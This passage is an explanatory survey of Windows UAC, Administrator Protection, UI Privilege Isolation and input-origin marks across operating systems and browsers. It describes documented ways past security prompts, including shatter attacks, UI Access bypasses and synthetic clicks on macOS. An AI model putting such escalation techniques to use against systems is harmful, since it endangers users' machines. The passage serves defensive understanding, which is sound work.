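The secure desktop is harder to turn off than it looks because two sets of policies control it in Windows 7. Microsoft explained that the developers had added secure-desktop options to the prompt policies and then, late in the schedule, revived the older policy because that was quicker than adding another option. If any applicable policy requires the secure desktop, Windows uses it. This is the safer choice, but an administrator who changes only one policy may see no effect. If a genuine prompt appears without dimming the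 screen, the secure desktop is off.

After complaints about the number of prompts in Vista, Microsoft introduced automatic elevation in Windows 7, which lets selected Windows programs gain administrator rights without a prompt. Users can restore the prompts by moving a slider in the control panel to its highest level, but Forshaw observes that few do. At the lowest level, "Never notify", Windows shows no prompts and approves every request from an administrator and refuses every request from a standard user.

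Automatic elevation let attackers avoid the trusted path by misusing one of the selected programs to run their own code with administrator rights. No prompt appears, so attackers don't have to forge one and users have nothing to notice. In January 2026, Forshaw counted 81 UAC bypass techniques in UACMe, a public collection. Microsoft has fixed some, but others still work silently on the latest version of Windows 11.

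A remote support helper who connects through Remote Desktop sees the prompt as a local user would. Tools that share the user's existing desktop are more awkward, because a program running with the user's rights cannot see or click anything on the secure desktop, so the helper cannot see the prompt when an administrator's password is needed.

Windows has an exemption for this case, off by default, that lets programs with the UI Access flag, including Microsoft's Remote Assistance, move a standard user's prompts to the ordinary desktop. The helper can then answer them, but malware on that desktop can again paint over the prompt just as someone is about to type an administrator's password. A support tool with its own system service can avoid this risk by working on the secure desktop, but it then becomes part of the TCB.

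### Why Microsoft does not treat UAC as a security boundary

In its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft classes UAC as a defence-in-depth feature, which makes attacks harder but has limitations by design, rather than as a security boundary. Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, and it intends to release a security update when someone finds a sufficiently serious way across one. By default, it does not release security updates for UAC bypasses, and it pays no bounty to people who report them.

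The main limitation is that an administrator's limited and privileged programs run under the same account. They share a profile, which includes the user's files and part of the registry, the database where Windows keeps settings. A limited program can therefore change a file or setting that a privileged program will later read and act on. Microsoft recognises a boundary between users, but here both programs belong to the same user.

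UAC separates privileged programs more strongly when a standard user enters an administrator's credentials than when an administrator approves a consent prompt. The privileged program runs under the other account, with its own profile, and Windows never elevates anything automatically. But the user must type a valuable password into a prompt that malware can imitate, while the consent prompt requires no password that malware could steal.

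### Administrator Protection

Microsoft's attempt to combine the advantages of both is Administrator Protection, an optional replacement for the consent prompt in Windows 11. It gives each administrator a separate account for privileged work, and that account has no password. A Microsoft security reviewer who posts as spoofy (2025), in *Evolving the Windows User Model*, described how it works:

1. The administrator logs in and receives only a limited token.
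2. The first time a program needs administrator rights, Windows creates a hidden local account linked to the user's own. For a user called BobFoo, it would be `admin_BobFoo`. Only certain system processes can log in to it.
3. Windows asks the user to authorise the request through Windows Hello, its system for identifying people by face, fingerprint or PIN. Administrators can choose a simple confirmation instead.
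4. If the user agrees, Windows logs in to the hidden account and starts the program there with a new token.
5. Windows destroys the token when the program ends. The next request starts again with a new authorisation.

The hidden account has its own files and registry settings, so a limited program can no longer plant something in a shared profile for a privileged program to pick up. Automatic elevation is gone except for some start-up entries that only an administrator can edit. According to spoofy, this ended automatic elevation for 23 programs and roughly 92 COM interfaces, which are components that other programs can call. Administrator Protection fully or partly stopped all but one of the 79 known UAC bypasses that Microsoft tested.

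Administrator Protection's improvements are mostly behind the prompt, and a program can still draw an imitation of the prompt itself. Forshaw regards the feature as a third mode of UAC, since it uses the same infrastructure and code with some changes. Windows Hello reduces what a fake prompt can collect, because a user who signs in with a face or fingerprint doesn't type a secret. If the user falls back on a PIN or password, the fake prompt can still capture it.

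Some attacks still work despite the new separation. A program that the user approves may load a malicious library from an unsafe folder, and the prompt does not show the library. The prompt controls only the creation of a privileged token, so malware that obtains an existing one needs no further permission. Forshaw found nine ways around the feature in test versions, and Microsoft has fixed all nine.

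Microsoft first released Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025, for Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2, but disabled it on 1 December because of an application compatibility problem. It returned for testers on 6 March 2026, in the build described in Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). A gradual public release began with the update described in Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). The feature is off by default, although spoofy had expected it to be on by default eventually.

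According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), the feature supports the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows, but not yet Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops. Some programs need changes because they expect always to have administrator rights, or to find the same profile with and without them. In the discussion below Brink's tutorial, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, one user reported that AMD and Logitech services requested administrator rights at every login. Two others reported that the feature was already on after the August update, although its stated default is off. These are only a few forum posts, but an administrator can easily check the setting after updating.

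Microsoft has also changed its description of the protection. In January 2025, spoofy called it a security boundary, and in earlier text, which Brink's tutorial still reproduces, Microsoft promised to fix any reported security bugs. As late as 9 June 2026, a bypass appeared in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities with a severity of 7.8 out of 10, according to *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. But according to the August release notes, Administrator Protection "is not classified as a formal security boundary". Organisations that turn it on get much better separation than UAC provides, but they can no longer assume that Microsoft will treat every new bypass as a vulnerability to fix.

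## Stopping programs from operating each other's windows

When a user approves a UAC prompt, Windows leaves the secure desktop, and the newly privileged program opens its window on the ordinary desktop beside programs with far fewer rights. If one of those programs could type into the new window, malware would only have to wait for the user to approve a useful program and then operate it. Before Vista, Windows had nothing to stop a program from typing into a more privileged program's window on the same desktop.

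### Messages without a verified sender

Windows sends programs messages describing user actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a scroll bar. Programs also send messages to coordinate their own windows or to communicate with other programs, as Microsoft (2002) explained in a security bulletin.

Before Vista, a program could send a message to any window on the same desktop. The receiving program could not tell whether a keystroke came from the keyboard or from another program, because the message carried no proof of its origin. It also could not restrict who sent it messages. Windows lets the owner of a file specify who may open it, and desktops have similar access lists. *Shatter-proofing Windows*, a paper by Close, Karp and Stiegler of Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, points out that individual windows have no such lists.

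Letting programs operate each other's windows did little harm while every program on the desktop had the same rights. The danger came from privileged programs, such as antivirus services, that opened windows on the user's desktop.

### The shatter attack

In *Exploiting the Win32 API* (August 2002), the security researcher Kristin Paget announced a new class of attack that used this weakness. It became known as the shatter attack, after Paget's demonstration program. According to The Register's *Win32 API utterly and irredeemably broken* (2002), the demonstration took a user from a guest account to full control of the computer through an antivirus program's window. Some messages placed the attacker's code in the antivirus program's memory as if it were ordinary text, and a timer message made the program run it.

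Paget said that the flaws dated from the first version of Windows NT in 1993 and that no patch could fix them. Microsoft first replied in September, in *Information About Reported Architectural Flaw in Windows* (2002), that Windows had no such flaw and that the privileged service was at fault. It said that all services on the user's desktop were "peers" by design, so a service with high privileges should not open a window there. Microsoft had documented the problem as early as 1994, but admitted that a few of its own services broke this rule.

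Microsoft also pointed out that an attacker had to log in to the computer and would gain no rights on the wider network. Close and colleagues thought these points disingenuous, because viruses and worms already run code in a user's session without the attacker logging in, and losing every local file is a serious harm to the user even if the network is safe.

By December, Microsoft had reversed its position and said that a privileged program could safely share the desktop if it checked every request before acting on it. The actual problem was the timer message, which could make a program run code at an address chosen by the sender, regardless of the program's checks. Microsoft released a patch that limited the message to calling functions the receiving program had registered itself.

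Seven months later, Microsoft (2003) fixed a similar flaw in Utility Manager, the Windows 2000 program that starts and stops accessibility tools. Paget had reported this one too. A list in the program's window accepted a different message that could also make the program run the sender's code. That same week, the security company iDEFENSE warned in *Win32 Message Vulnerabilities Redux* (2003) that the first patch had led many people to believe the problem was over.

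Paget was right that the flaw lay in the design. Microsoft's approach required every privileged program to check every kind of message correctly, and one mistake could give an attacker control of the whole computer. Even perfect checking would not protect a command window, because it runs whatever someone types and forged keystrokes look the same as real ones. Paget concluded in slides for the 2003 Black Hat security conference that general protection would require changes to the architecture or new programming interfaces.

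### Two repairs tested at Hewlett-Packard

Microsoft's remark about peers suggested putting programs with different rights on different desktops. Close and colleagues tried this and found that a program could move itself to another desktop by guessing the desktop's name. Their test program then minimised the windows there without any special privilege. The secure desktop does not have this weakness, because its access list keeps ordinary programs out.

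Job objects, a Windows feature for managing groups of processes, worked better. One setting stops processes in a job from using windows that belong to processes outside the job. With this setting on, a shatter attack could still find its target window but could not change anything in it.

Most programs ran normally, although they could no longer paste text or drag items to windows outside their job. The researchers also found a bug that let a message addressed to every window at once reach windows outside the job, so their test program could close all the open windows on the screen. When they reported it, Microsoft replied that it did not appear to be a security vulnerability.

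### What Windows Vista changed

Vista introduced ranks for processes, a rule about messages between ranks and a separate place for services.

The ranks are integrity levels, and Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* describes four main ones. Most programs run at medium, programs with administrator rights run at high, and system services run at system. A few programs that need very few rights, such as Internet Explorer in its protected mode, run at low. The checks stay on even if an administrator disables UAC.

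The rule is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI), under which a process may not send most messages or input to windows of a higher integrity level. It works in three steps:

1. When a process first uses the graphics system, Windows records its integrity level and applies that level to all its windows.
2. When another process sends a message to one of these windows, Windows compares the two levels. If the sender's level is equal or higher, Windows delivers the message.
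3. If the sender's level is lower, Windows discards most messages that would change something. It generally delivers requests to read, such as a request for the window's text.

UIPI also stops a lower-level process from loading code into a higher-level one or attaching hooks to it, which let one program watch or alter the messages another receives. A higher-level program can choose to accept certain messages from lower-level programs. Microsoft's *ChangeWindowMessageFilter function (winuser.h)* advises developers to make these exceptions for specific windows instead of a whole process.

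Vista also put services and users in separate sessions. A session is the set of programs and desktops belonging to one login. In earlier versions of Windows, services shared Session 0 with the first user to log in. Vista reserves Session 0 for the system and puts the first user in Session 1. According to Microsoft's *Impact of Session 0 Isolation on Services and Drivers in Windows Vista* (2006), messages sent from one session to another never arrive.

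The move broke services that displayed their own dialog boxes. An installer running as a service might wait forever for an answer to a question nobody could see, and seem frozen to the user. Microsoft told developers to show such questions through a separate program in the user's session, which would pass the answer back to the service. The service still has to check that answer, because other programs in the session may be able to tamper with the program that collected it.

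UIPI does not stop programs at the same integrity level from operating each other's windows, so it does not protect a password manager from a malicious game if both run at medium. It also does not stop a lower-level program from painting over a higher-level window. Because UIPI protects only the input half of the trusted path and not the output half, the consent prompt still needs the secure desktop.

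### One keystroke, three outcomes

Suppose a user opens a command window with administrator rights. A malicious program at the medium level has been waiting for such a window and tries to type a command into it.

| | What Windows does | Result in the command window | What the sending program learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Vista | Delivers the keystroke | The command runs with the window's rights | The call succeeded |
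| With UIPI | Blocks the keystroke, because medium is below high | Nothing | Depends on the method it used |
| With UI Access | Delivers the keystroke | The command runs with administrator rights | The call succeeded |

Windows had no integrity levels before Vista, so the closest equivalent to the first row is a command window that a standard user opened under an administrator's account.

Under UIPI, when a program sends the keystroke as a message, Windows reports success even though it has discarded the message. If the program instead calls SendInput, which adds synthetic input to the keyboard stream, the call fails. However, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, neither the return value nor the error code identifies UIPI as the cause. This makes honest mistakes hard to diagnose. If an automation tool works in ordinary windows but has no effect in those of programs running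 as administrator, UIPI is the likely reason.

The third outcome requires UI Access, a flag that exempts accessibility programs from many UIPI restrictions. When a program with this flag starts from an administrator's limited session, Windows raises it to the high level, the same level as the command window.

For a standard user, Windows raises the program only slightly above medium, and sources disagree about whether it can then reach an administrator's windows. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* says it cannot. But James Forshaw of Google Project Zero says it can still send them messages, and Microsoft's own design document says UI Access programs can drive any application window. An organisation should assume the keystroke gets through unless it has tested its own version of Windows.

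### Why accessibility software needed an exception

UIPI would have kept some people who rely on assistive software from using programs that run with administrator rights. A screen reader running with the user's limited rights could not properly read those programs' windows or press their buttons, and an on-screen keyboard could not type into them.

Windows starts UI Access programs without asking for consent. If it displayed a prompt first, a person might need the accessibility program to answer the prompt that would start it. The system service that launches the program checks three conditions instead:

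- The program's manifest must request UI Access.
- The program must have a digital signature that leads back to an authority the computer trusts.
- The program must be in a folder that only administrators can change, such as Program Files. An administrator can switch this condition off.

Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program that requires UI* (2012) explains that if programs only had to ask for UI Access, all malware would ask. The signature identifies the developer and lets the certificate authority revoke permission later. The protected folder stops an attacker from placing a malicious library beside the program for it to load.

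These conditions don't require the program to help anyone with a disability. Microsoft tells developers not to request UI Access for other purposes, but Windows grants it to any program that meets the conditions. Forshaw notes that an ordinary code-signing certificate is enough. Besides clicking and typing, a program with the flag can, according to Microsoft, read keyboard input intended for programs at every integrity level, which would include passwords.

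UI Access programs still cannot operate a consent prompt on the secure desktop. The remote-support setting removes this limit by moving a standard user's prompts to the ordinary desktop. When the setting is off, the helper's session pauses whenever a prompt appears. The user can tick a box in Remote Assistance to let the helper respond, but Microsoft says this brings up another elevation prompt on the secure desktop. A standard user does not have the administrator's password needed to answer it.

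### Nine ways past Administrator Protection

Administrator Protection, which runs privileged programs under a hidden account, inherited UI Access almost unchanged. In January and February 2026, Forshaw published details of the nine bypasses found during the feature's testing, five of which stemmed from UI Access.

Accessibility programs still ran under the user's own account, not the hidden one, and Windows still raised them to the high level without asking. A process at that level could take over any other high-level process with a window on the same desktop, even one running under a different account. The window could be hidden, like those some Windows components create just to receive messages. An attacker who got code into an accessibility program could therefore reach the hidden account's programs without a prompt.

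Forshaw found several ways to get that code in, or to obtain the flag without it. Each one broke an assumption in the design:

- Windows assumed that only administrators could put a program in a protected folder. Its installer for packaged apps could put a signed program in one for an ordinary user.
- Windows assumed that a trusted accessibility program would load only trusted code. The On-Screen Keyboard used a setting that the user's other programs could change to decide where to find part of its code.
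- The launching service assumed that the options supplied by its caller were harmless. Some gave the caller control over the new process.
- The service assumed that a file's location would mean the same thing when it started the program as when it checked it. The caller could change the meaning in between.
- Windows assumed that lowering a process's integrity level would always remove its UI Access flag. At least one part of the kernel lowered the level but left the flag in place.

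Several of these weaknesses were old, and Microsoft had not prioritised them while they defeated only UAC. Forshaw had already described one of them publicly. In the January post, Google Project Zero also described a bypass unrelated to UI Access. It depended on five separate behaviours of the operating system, including a recent security improvement, rather than on a single bug. Forshaw had known about the underlying weakness for years but found a practical use for it only when Administrator Protection changed how Windows creates login sessions.

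Besides fixing the nine bypasses, Microsoft changed the UI Access mechanism. Accessibility programs now run with a restricted copy of the hidden account's token instead of the user's token, so they no longer pick up settings that the user's other programs have altered. Because the change depends on the hidden account, it doesn't protect computers still using ordinary UAC. Even with Administrator Protection on, an attacker who gets code into any high-level process can use that process to take over others. Forshaw thought Microsoft could have been bolder, for instance by letting users grant specific extra rights for specific tasks.

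### Later flaws in the same machinery

Researchers have continued to find flaws in this part of Windows. CVE-2026-42829, the Administrator Protection bypass from June 2026, affected versions before that month's security update. INCIBE attributes it to improper access control, but that category is too broad to tell whether UI Access was involved.

The same update fixed a flaw in UI Automation, the interface that accessibility programs use to read and control other programs. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-45597* (2026), two operations could change a shared list of connections at the same time, and a process at the low level could exploit this to reach the medium level. The fix lets only one operation change the list at a time. The flaw matters because browsers and other programs that handle untrusted content often run at the low level to limit the damage if an attacker takes them over.

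ATBroker, the Windows component that manages accessibility programs, has had at least two flaws with 2026 catalogue numbers. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists one from March, in which wrong permissions on an important resource let an attacker who already had access to the computer gain more rights. The other appears in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-61358 Windows Accessibility Infrastructure (ATBroker.exe) Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*.

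### Counting every exception in the trusted computing base

Every permitted way for one program to operate another's interface becomes part of the TCB. In Windows, this includes each program with UI Access and the service that launches it. It also includes whatever the launch depends on, such as the list of protected folders, the authorities that vouch for signatures and any settings the program reads as it starts. A mistake in any of these can let malware type into an administrator's window, even if UIPI works correctly.

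A system must allow some exceptions, because people who rely on accessibility software could not otherwise use privileged programs. But the exceptions can be narrower than the one in Windows. A magnifier needs to see other windows and an on-screen keyboard needs to type into them, yet both use the same flag and receive the same powers. Separate permissions for reading windows and for operating them would limit what an attacker gains by taking over either program. Running exempted programs under an account that other programs cannot alter, as Microsoft now does with Administrator Protection, removes another route of attack.

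An administrator can also check which programs on a computer use the exception. Forshaw describes searching the protected folders for programs whose manifests request UI Access. Any program found this way that nobody needs for accessibility or remote support is a candidate for removal.

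## Telling physical input from synthetic input

UIPI compares the integrity levels of two programs, so it cannot determine whether a keystroke came from a person. Code that must reject synthetic input at a sensitive moment needs an origin mark, a label that records whether a device or a program produced an event. Desktop systems and web browsers have several kinds of origin mark, but an attacker can bypass all of them by inserting input at the right point.

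### Where software can insert a keystroke

Suppose a person presses Enter to answer a question on a web page.

1. The keyboard reports over USB or Bluetooth that a key has gone down. Any gadget that identifies itself as a keyboard can send the same report.
2. A driver in the kernel turns the report into an input event. A program with enough privileges can create a virtual keyboard here.
3. The window server receives the event and works out which window should get it. Most automation tools insert their keystrokes just before this decision.
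4. The event joins the application's queue of messages. Some systems let another program put a message there directly, skipping the earlier stages.
5. The browser takes the event from the queue and passes it to the web page, whose own scripts can also create events.

A component can label an input event only by how the event reached it, because that is all it can observe. A window server can label a keystroke that a program sent to it directly, but a keystroke from a virtual keyboard arrives through a driver, just as one from a physical keyboard does.

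### Two marks in Windows

SendInput, the Windows function for synthetic input, works at the third stage. In *How do I simulate input without SendInput?*, Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen (2010) called it "just a backdoor into the same input mechanism" that keyboard and mouse drivers use. A program can insert several keystrokes in one call, and Microsoft guarantees that the user's own typing will not fall between them.

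A cruder way to fake input is to post a keyboard message straight into an application's queue. Chen (2025), in *You can’t simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited*, compared this to a prank call, because it works only if the program accepts the message as real input. One customer's attempt failed because the target program checked its messages against a keyboard hook, which posted messages bypass.

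Chen's blog, The Old New Thing (2005), explains that low-level hooks let a program watch each input event before Windows has chosen a window for it. According to Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*, every keystroke that reaches such a hook carries one flag showing whether a program injected it and another showing whether that program had a lower integrity level. Mouse events have a matching pair, described in Microsoft's *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*. However, to read the keyboard flags, a program has to watch everything the user types, as a keylogger does.

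Since Windows 8, an application can call GetCurrentInputMessageSource to find out whether the source of the message it is handling is "hardware", "injected", "system" or "unavailable". Microsoft counts input from a program with UI Access as hardware, so people who type with assistive software can still use an application that rejects injected input. But input from malware that has taken over an accessibility program also gets the same label as input from a real keyboard. The hook's flag covers injection from any process, so it can mark a keystroke as injected when GetCurrentInputMessageSource reports it as hardware.

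Windows CE, an older system for small devices, made a similar distinction. According to Microsoft's *GetMessageSource (Windows CE 5.0)*, its function for identifying the source of a keystroke reported posted messages as software but input from `keybd_event`, a predecessor of SendInput, as hardware.

### X11's flag and the extension that avoids it

In X11, the window system that Linux desktops used for decades, one program can send an event to another's window with a SendEvent request. The X11 server then sets a flag named `send_event` in the event. According to NetBSD's *XSendEvent(3)*, the sender cannot clear this flag.

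By default, the terminal program xterm discards keystrokes flagged as synthetic, and its manual describes accepting them as "a very large security hole". But Full Disclosure's *A short warning on the X11 Editres protocol* (2005) pointed out that xterm also obeyed an old protocol for adjusting a program's interface. Another program could use that protocol to turn the filter off, then type commands into the terminal.

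An attacker can more easily use XTEST, an extension for testing the X server without a person at the keyboard. Drake's *XTEST Extension Protocol* requires simulated events to take effect "just as if the corresponding input device action had occurred", so they arrive without the `send_event` flag. According to *X's two ways to send events to X clients (more or less)* (2023), this is why the automation tool xdotool works on programs that ignore SendEvent.

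Current X servers attribute XTEST events to a virtual device named after the extension. An application can identify this source through a newer input interface, but one that reads only ordinary X11 events cannot distinguish XTEST events from physical input.

### Virtual devices and Wayland

Linux also lets software insert input at the second stage. Through a kernel interface called uinput, a program can create a virtual keyboard or mouse and choose its name, manufacturer and model numbers. The kernel lists the device as virtual, so an administrator or a compositor can identify it, but the individual events are not marked as synthetic.

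The protection comes from restricting who may use uinput. *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure* describes uinput as requiring root permissions, but an administrator can open it to other accounts. Valve's device rules for its Steam games platform open it to whoever is logged in, because Steam presents game controllers as virtual devices. Every program that person runs can then create a virtual keyboard.

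Wayland, X11's successor, has no general equivalent of SendEvent or XTEST, so Peter Hutterer of Red Hat started libei, a library for emulated input. Its main difference from XTEST, according to the status update *libei* (2021), is that the compositor controls which programs may connect, which devices they can emulate and which events get through.

The *EI Protocol documentation* for libei describes a design in which emulated events reach the compositor over a separate connection from hardware events, so the compositor can tell them apart without relying on a flag from the sender. The project's introduction, libei (2020), suggests showing a warning sign in the task bar while emulated input is active.

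A program usually gets this connection through the RemoteDesktop portal, a service that handles requests from applications to control the desktop. Hutterer, in *libei integrations in the XDG RemoteDesktop and InputCapture portals*, describes how the two fit together. The exchange has four steps:

1. The program asks the portal for a session and names the kinds of device it wants, such as a keyboard.
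2. The desktop shows its own dialog asking the user to allow this.
3. If the user agrees, the portal gives the program a connection to the compositor.
4. The program sends its events over that connection, and the compositor can pause or close it.

The dialog can confuse people because a tool that only needs to type a few words triggers a request for remote desktop access. A program may also request permission that lasts until the user revokes it, so one approval can cover many later sessions.

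As Phoronix's *libei 1.0 Released For Better Supporting Emulated Input On Wayland* notes, the compositor can distinguish physical input from emulated input. A prompt that the compositor draws can therefore refuse emulated input. Wayland's keyboard messages to applications have no field for this distinction, so a password manager that draws its own prompt cannot do the same. The benefit is that an application cannot shut out people who depend on assistive input.

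### How synthetic clicks answered Apple's security prompts

Apple used origin marks to protect macOS security prompts, but Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle repeatedly found ways past them. His *Synthetic Reality* (Objective-See, 2018) begins with malware that had been clicking through prompts for years. DevilRobber, from 2011, used a script to answer the prompt that should have stopped it from copying passwords in the keychain, the Mac's password store. The adware Genieo located an alert on the screen and clicked "Allow" to install its browser extension.

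Apple responded by filtering clicks on certain protected prompts. The system dropped any click that did not come from the prompt's own process or from process 0, which represents the system itself. Programs could also get assistive access, but the user had to grant it by hand.

Wardle got past the filter by making the system produce the click through Mouse Keys, an accessibility feature that lets people control the pointer from the keyboard. Apple had not protected the checkbox that turns on Mouse Keys, so a program could tick the box with a synthetic click. The program then sent a synthetic keypress, which the system converted into a mouse click. That click carried the system's process number, and the protected prompt accepted it. Apple patched this flaw as CVE-2017-7150.

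Wardle found the next bypass by accident while testing the patch, when he made a copying error and sent an invalid pair of mouse events. macOS corrected one of them, and the corrected event again had process number 0. On a fully updated copy of High Sierra, the 2017 version of macOS, this was enough to approve a kernel extension, which is code that runs inside the kernel.

Loading an extension already required root access, but Apple had added the prompt to stop attackers with that access from loading a genuine, signed driver with a known flaw and exploiting it to take over the kernel. Some other prompts had no filter, including those that guarded location, contacts and calendar.

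Wardle presented these findings at the DEF CON security conference. In the talk's abstract, Wardle (2018) called Apple's patch incomplete. He also addressed the objection that a user would see the pointer move, explaining that malware could wait until nobody was using the computer and turn the brightness down to zero, since a dark screen still accepts clicks.

In both bypasses, the process number was accurate because the system had generated the click, but it identified the last code to handle the input instead of the program that had started it. The same problem can arise with speech recognition and on-screen keyboards, which also turn one kind of input into another. A reliable mark would have to stay with the input through every conversion.

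The next version of macOS, Mojave, ignored synthetic events everywhere unless the user had given the sending program permission. Wardle expected this to break many legitimate programs but called it "clearly the right approach". Users now grant the permission under Accessibility in the Mac's privacy settings.

Mojave had a gap too. To keep older software working, Apple exempted a list of applications from asking for permission. Wardle's June 2019 talk, *A SUBTLE CODE-SIGNING ISSUE*, showed that macOS checked these applications' signature details but not whether anyone had altered their program files or the files that came with them. Wardle added a malicious plug-in to the media player VLC, and macOS still accepted VLC as genuine.

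Wardle told The Hacker News (2019) that victims did not need to have VLC because an attacker could supply a copy. The disclosure came just before Apple's developer conference, according to SecurityWeek (2019), and WIRED counted it as the third time Wardle had broken these protections. Wardle's slides describe the bug as already mitigated.

The slides also explain how developers of Mac security tools can protect their alerts. For each click, an application can read the source process and a value that is zero if the click is synthetic. It can then ignore clicks from sources it does not trust.

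While Apple's secure event input is on, usually because the user is typing in a password field, macOS withholds keystrokes from other programs that monitor the keyboard. The feature does not establish whether the user or a program supplied the input.

### What "trusted" means in a browser

Scripts on a web page can create a click and send it to any button on that page. The DOM Standard, which defines how browsers handle events, therefore gives every event a read-only property called `isTrusted`. The browser sets it to true for events it generates itself and false for events that a script dispatches. Calling a button's `click()` method from a script also produces an event marked false.

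Browsers use trusted events to decide what a page may do. Under the HTML Standard, trusted mouse presses, completed taps and most keypresses count as user activation. Sticky activation shows that the user has interacted with the page and lasts as long as the page does. Transient activation expires within a few seconds. A page needs transient activation to open a new window or fill the screen, and opening a window uses it up, so one click cannot open several windows.

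User activation shows that somebody recently interacted with the page, but not that they wanted what the page did next. For example, a click on "Play" can open an advertisement.

`isTrusted` also doesn't detect input generated by programs outside the page. If a program sends the browser a click through SendInput, XTEST or libei, the browser handles it as ordinary input and sets `isTrusted` to true on the resulting event. WebDriver, the W3C standard for automated browser testing, likewise requires generated events to be indistinguishable from a real user's, including having `isTrusted` set to true. Otherwise, a test could not exercise the parts of a site that depend on user activation.

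Chrome's debugging protocol has commands that send mouse and keyboard events through the browser's normal input handling. It also has an option that makes Chrome treat a script run through the protocol as if the user had started it.

In all these cases, the browser generated the event on instructions from outside the page, so the event is "trusted" by the standard's definition. WebDriver also defines a property, `navigator.webdriver`, that pages can read to check whether automation controls the browser. It applies to the whole browser rather than to individual clicks, and whoever controls the browser can conceal it.

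Restricting who can connect is the more useful defence. Since version 136, released in 2025, Chrome has ignored the usual switches for remote debugging when they apply to the user's default profile, because malware had been using them to steal login cookies.

### The marks compared

| System | Who sets the mark | Who can read it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows hook flags | The window manager | Programs with a low-level hook | A malicious driver |
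| Windows message source | The window manager | The application handling the message | A UI Access program, or a malicious driver |
| X11 `send_event` | The X server | The receiving application | XTEST |
| Linux uinput | The kernel lists the device as virtual but does not mark events | The compositor or an administrator, by inspecting the device | Code that checks only events |
| Wayland with libei | The compositor, from the connection used | The compositor | A uinput device |
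| macOS event source | The system | The prompt or receiving application | Input that the system converts, or a subverted program with permission |
| Browser `isTrusted` | The browser | Scripts on the page | WebDriver, the debugging protocol or synthetic input from the operating system |

### Twelve attacks through accessibility functions

A mark is useful only if the receiving software checks it. Jang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *A11y Attacks*, looked for such checks in Windows 8.1, Ubuntu 13.10, iOS 6 and Android 4.4. They assumed the attacker controlled one ordinary program with access to accessibility functions.

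Researchers have argued that a safe system needs checks in three places. The assistive program should confirm that the input it receives came from the user. The operating system should limit which applications the assistive program can control. Each application should be able to tell assistive input from hardware input and decide how to respond.

None of the four systems had all three checks, and none let applications perform the last one precisely. Windows 8.1 already had its message-source function, but an application cannot use it to distinguish a UI Access program's input from keyboard input.

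The researchers described twelve attacks, eleven of them new. On Windows, the built-in speech recognition program ran with administrator rights and accepted commands from the computer's own speakers, so malware with few rights could gain more rights by playing artificial speech. Windows Explorer asked for confirmation before writing to a system folder, but it drew the dialog itself at the medium integrity level, so other programs at that level could click "Continue".

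When an iOS app wanted to send an email or text message, the system drew a separate confirmation window, but that window accepted synthetic touches. One of the Android attacks targeted the Moto X, which checked the owner's voice before taking spoken commands. Malware could record the activation phrase and play it back later.

Jang and colleagues traced many of the problems to shared code. On Android, a finger tap and a request from an accessibility service called the same function. This made standard buttons work with assistive software without any effort from developers, but it discarded information about where the input came from.

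They recommended letting developers block synthetic input to individual buttons, and separating the permission to read other applications from the permission to control them. They also proposed consent prompts designed for people with disabilities. For example, a computer could read the question aloud to a blind user, who would answer with the F or J key, which people can find by touch. Without such prompts, a system that rejects all synthetic input when asking for consent may also reject the only input a person can give.

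The findings describe systems from more than a decade ago. Before the paper was published, Apple's iOS 7 update had removed the functions that the researchers had exploited to synthesise touches and take screenshots.

### Checking for a person below the operating system

In *Not-a-Bot*, Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2009) tried to prove that a person was using a computer even if an attacker controlled its operating system. They wanted to help websites and mail servers distinguish people's requests from those of botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam and flood websites with traffic.

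The NAB system used a small program called an attester. It ran below the operating system, inside the Xen hypervisor (software that runs operating systems as virtual machines), where it could monitor the keyboard and mouse directly. A security chip released the attester's signing key only if the attester had started unmodified.

To send an email, NAB worked as follows:

1. The mail program calculated *d*, a short fingerprint of the whole message, and asked the attester to sign it.
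2. The attester looked up δₖ, the time since the last keystroke, and δₘ, the time since the last mouse click. It refused if the activity was older than the limits, Δₖ and Δₘ, that the application had set.
3. Otherwise, it signed the set (*d*, *n*, δₘ, δₖ), where *n* was a number for use only once, and attached a certificate of its own integrity.
4. The mail server checked the signature, recalculated the fingerprint, compared the times with its own limits and rejected any *n* it had already seen.

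Gummadi and colleagues acknowledged that the attester would get better evidence by taking over the screen and asking the user, as UAC does. They decided against it because people found UAC's prompts annoying and would get used to clicking OK. They also considered comparing the message with what the user had recently typed, but handling frequent edits and switches between windows would have made the program too complicated.

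The test of NAB combined a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel with recordings of spam and bot traffic. Some of the simulated bots waited for real activity before making a request. In the worst case, NAB cut the spam that got past a filter by more than 92 per cent without losing any legitimate email. It identified more than 89 per cent of the requests in floods simulated with recordings of sudden surges in legitimate visitors, and more than 87 per cent of fraudulent clicks on advertisements.

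The attester itself had fewer than 500 lines of code. With the hypervisor and a stripped-down kernel, the trusted software came to about 30,000 lines, compared with more than five million in an ordinary Xen installation. Signing took less than 10 milliseconds.

NAB relied on timing, so a bot could wait until the user typed something in a game, then claim that keystroke as evidence for a spam message. The attester limited this by signing at most one request per interval, which was one second for email. This limit works against spam because spammers depend on volume, but it would not protect a permission prompt, where malware may need only one false approval.

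NAB came closer to a trusted path in how it handled scripts that send email while nobody is at the computer. The user pressed a reserved sequence, Ctrl+Alt+F4, and entered the number of messages to approve in advance. A bot that impersonated the script could still use up those approvals.

### When a device types by itself

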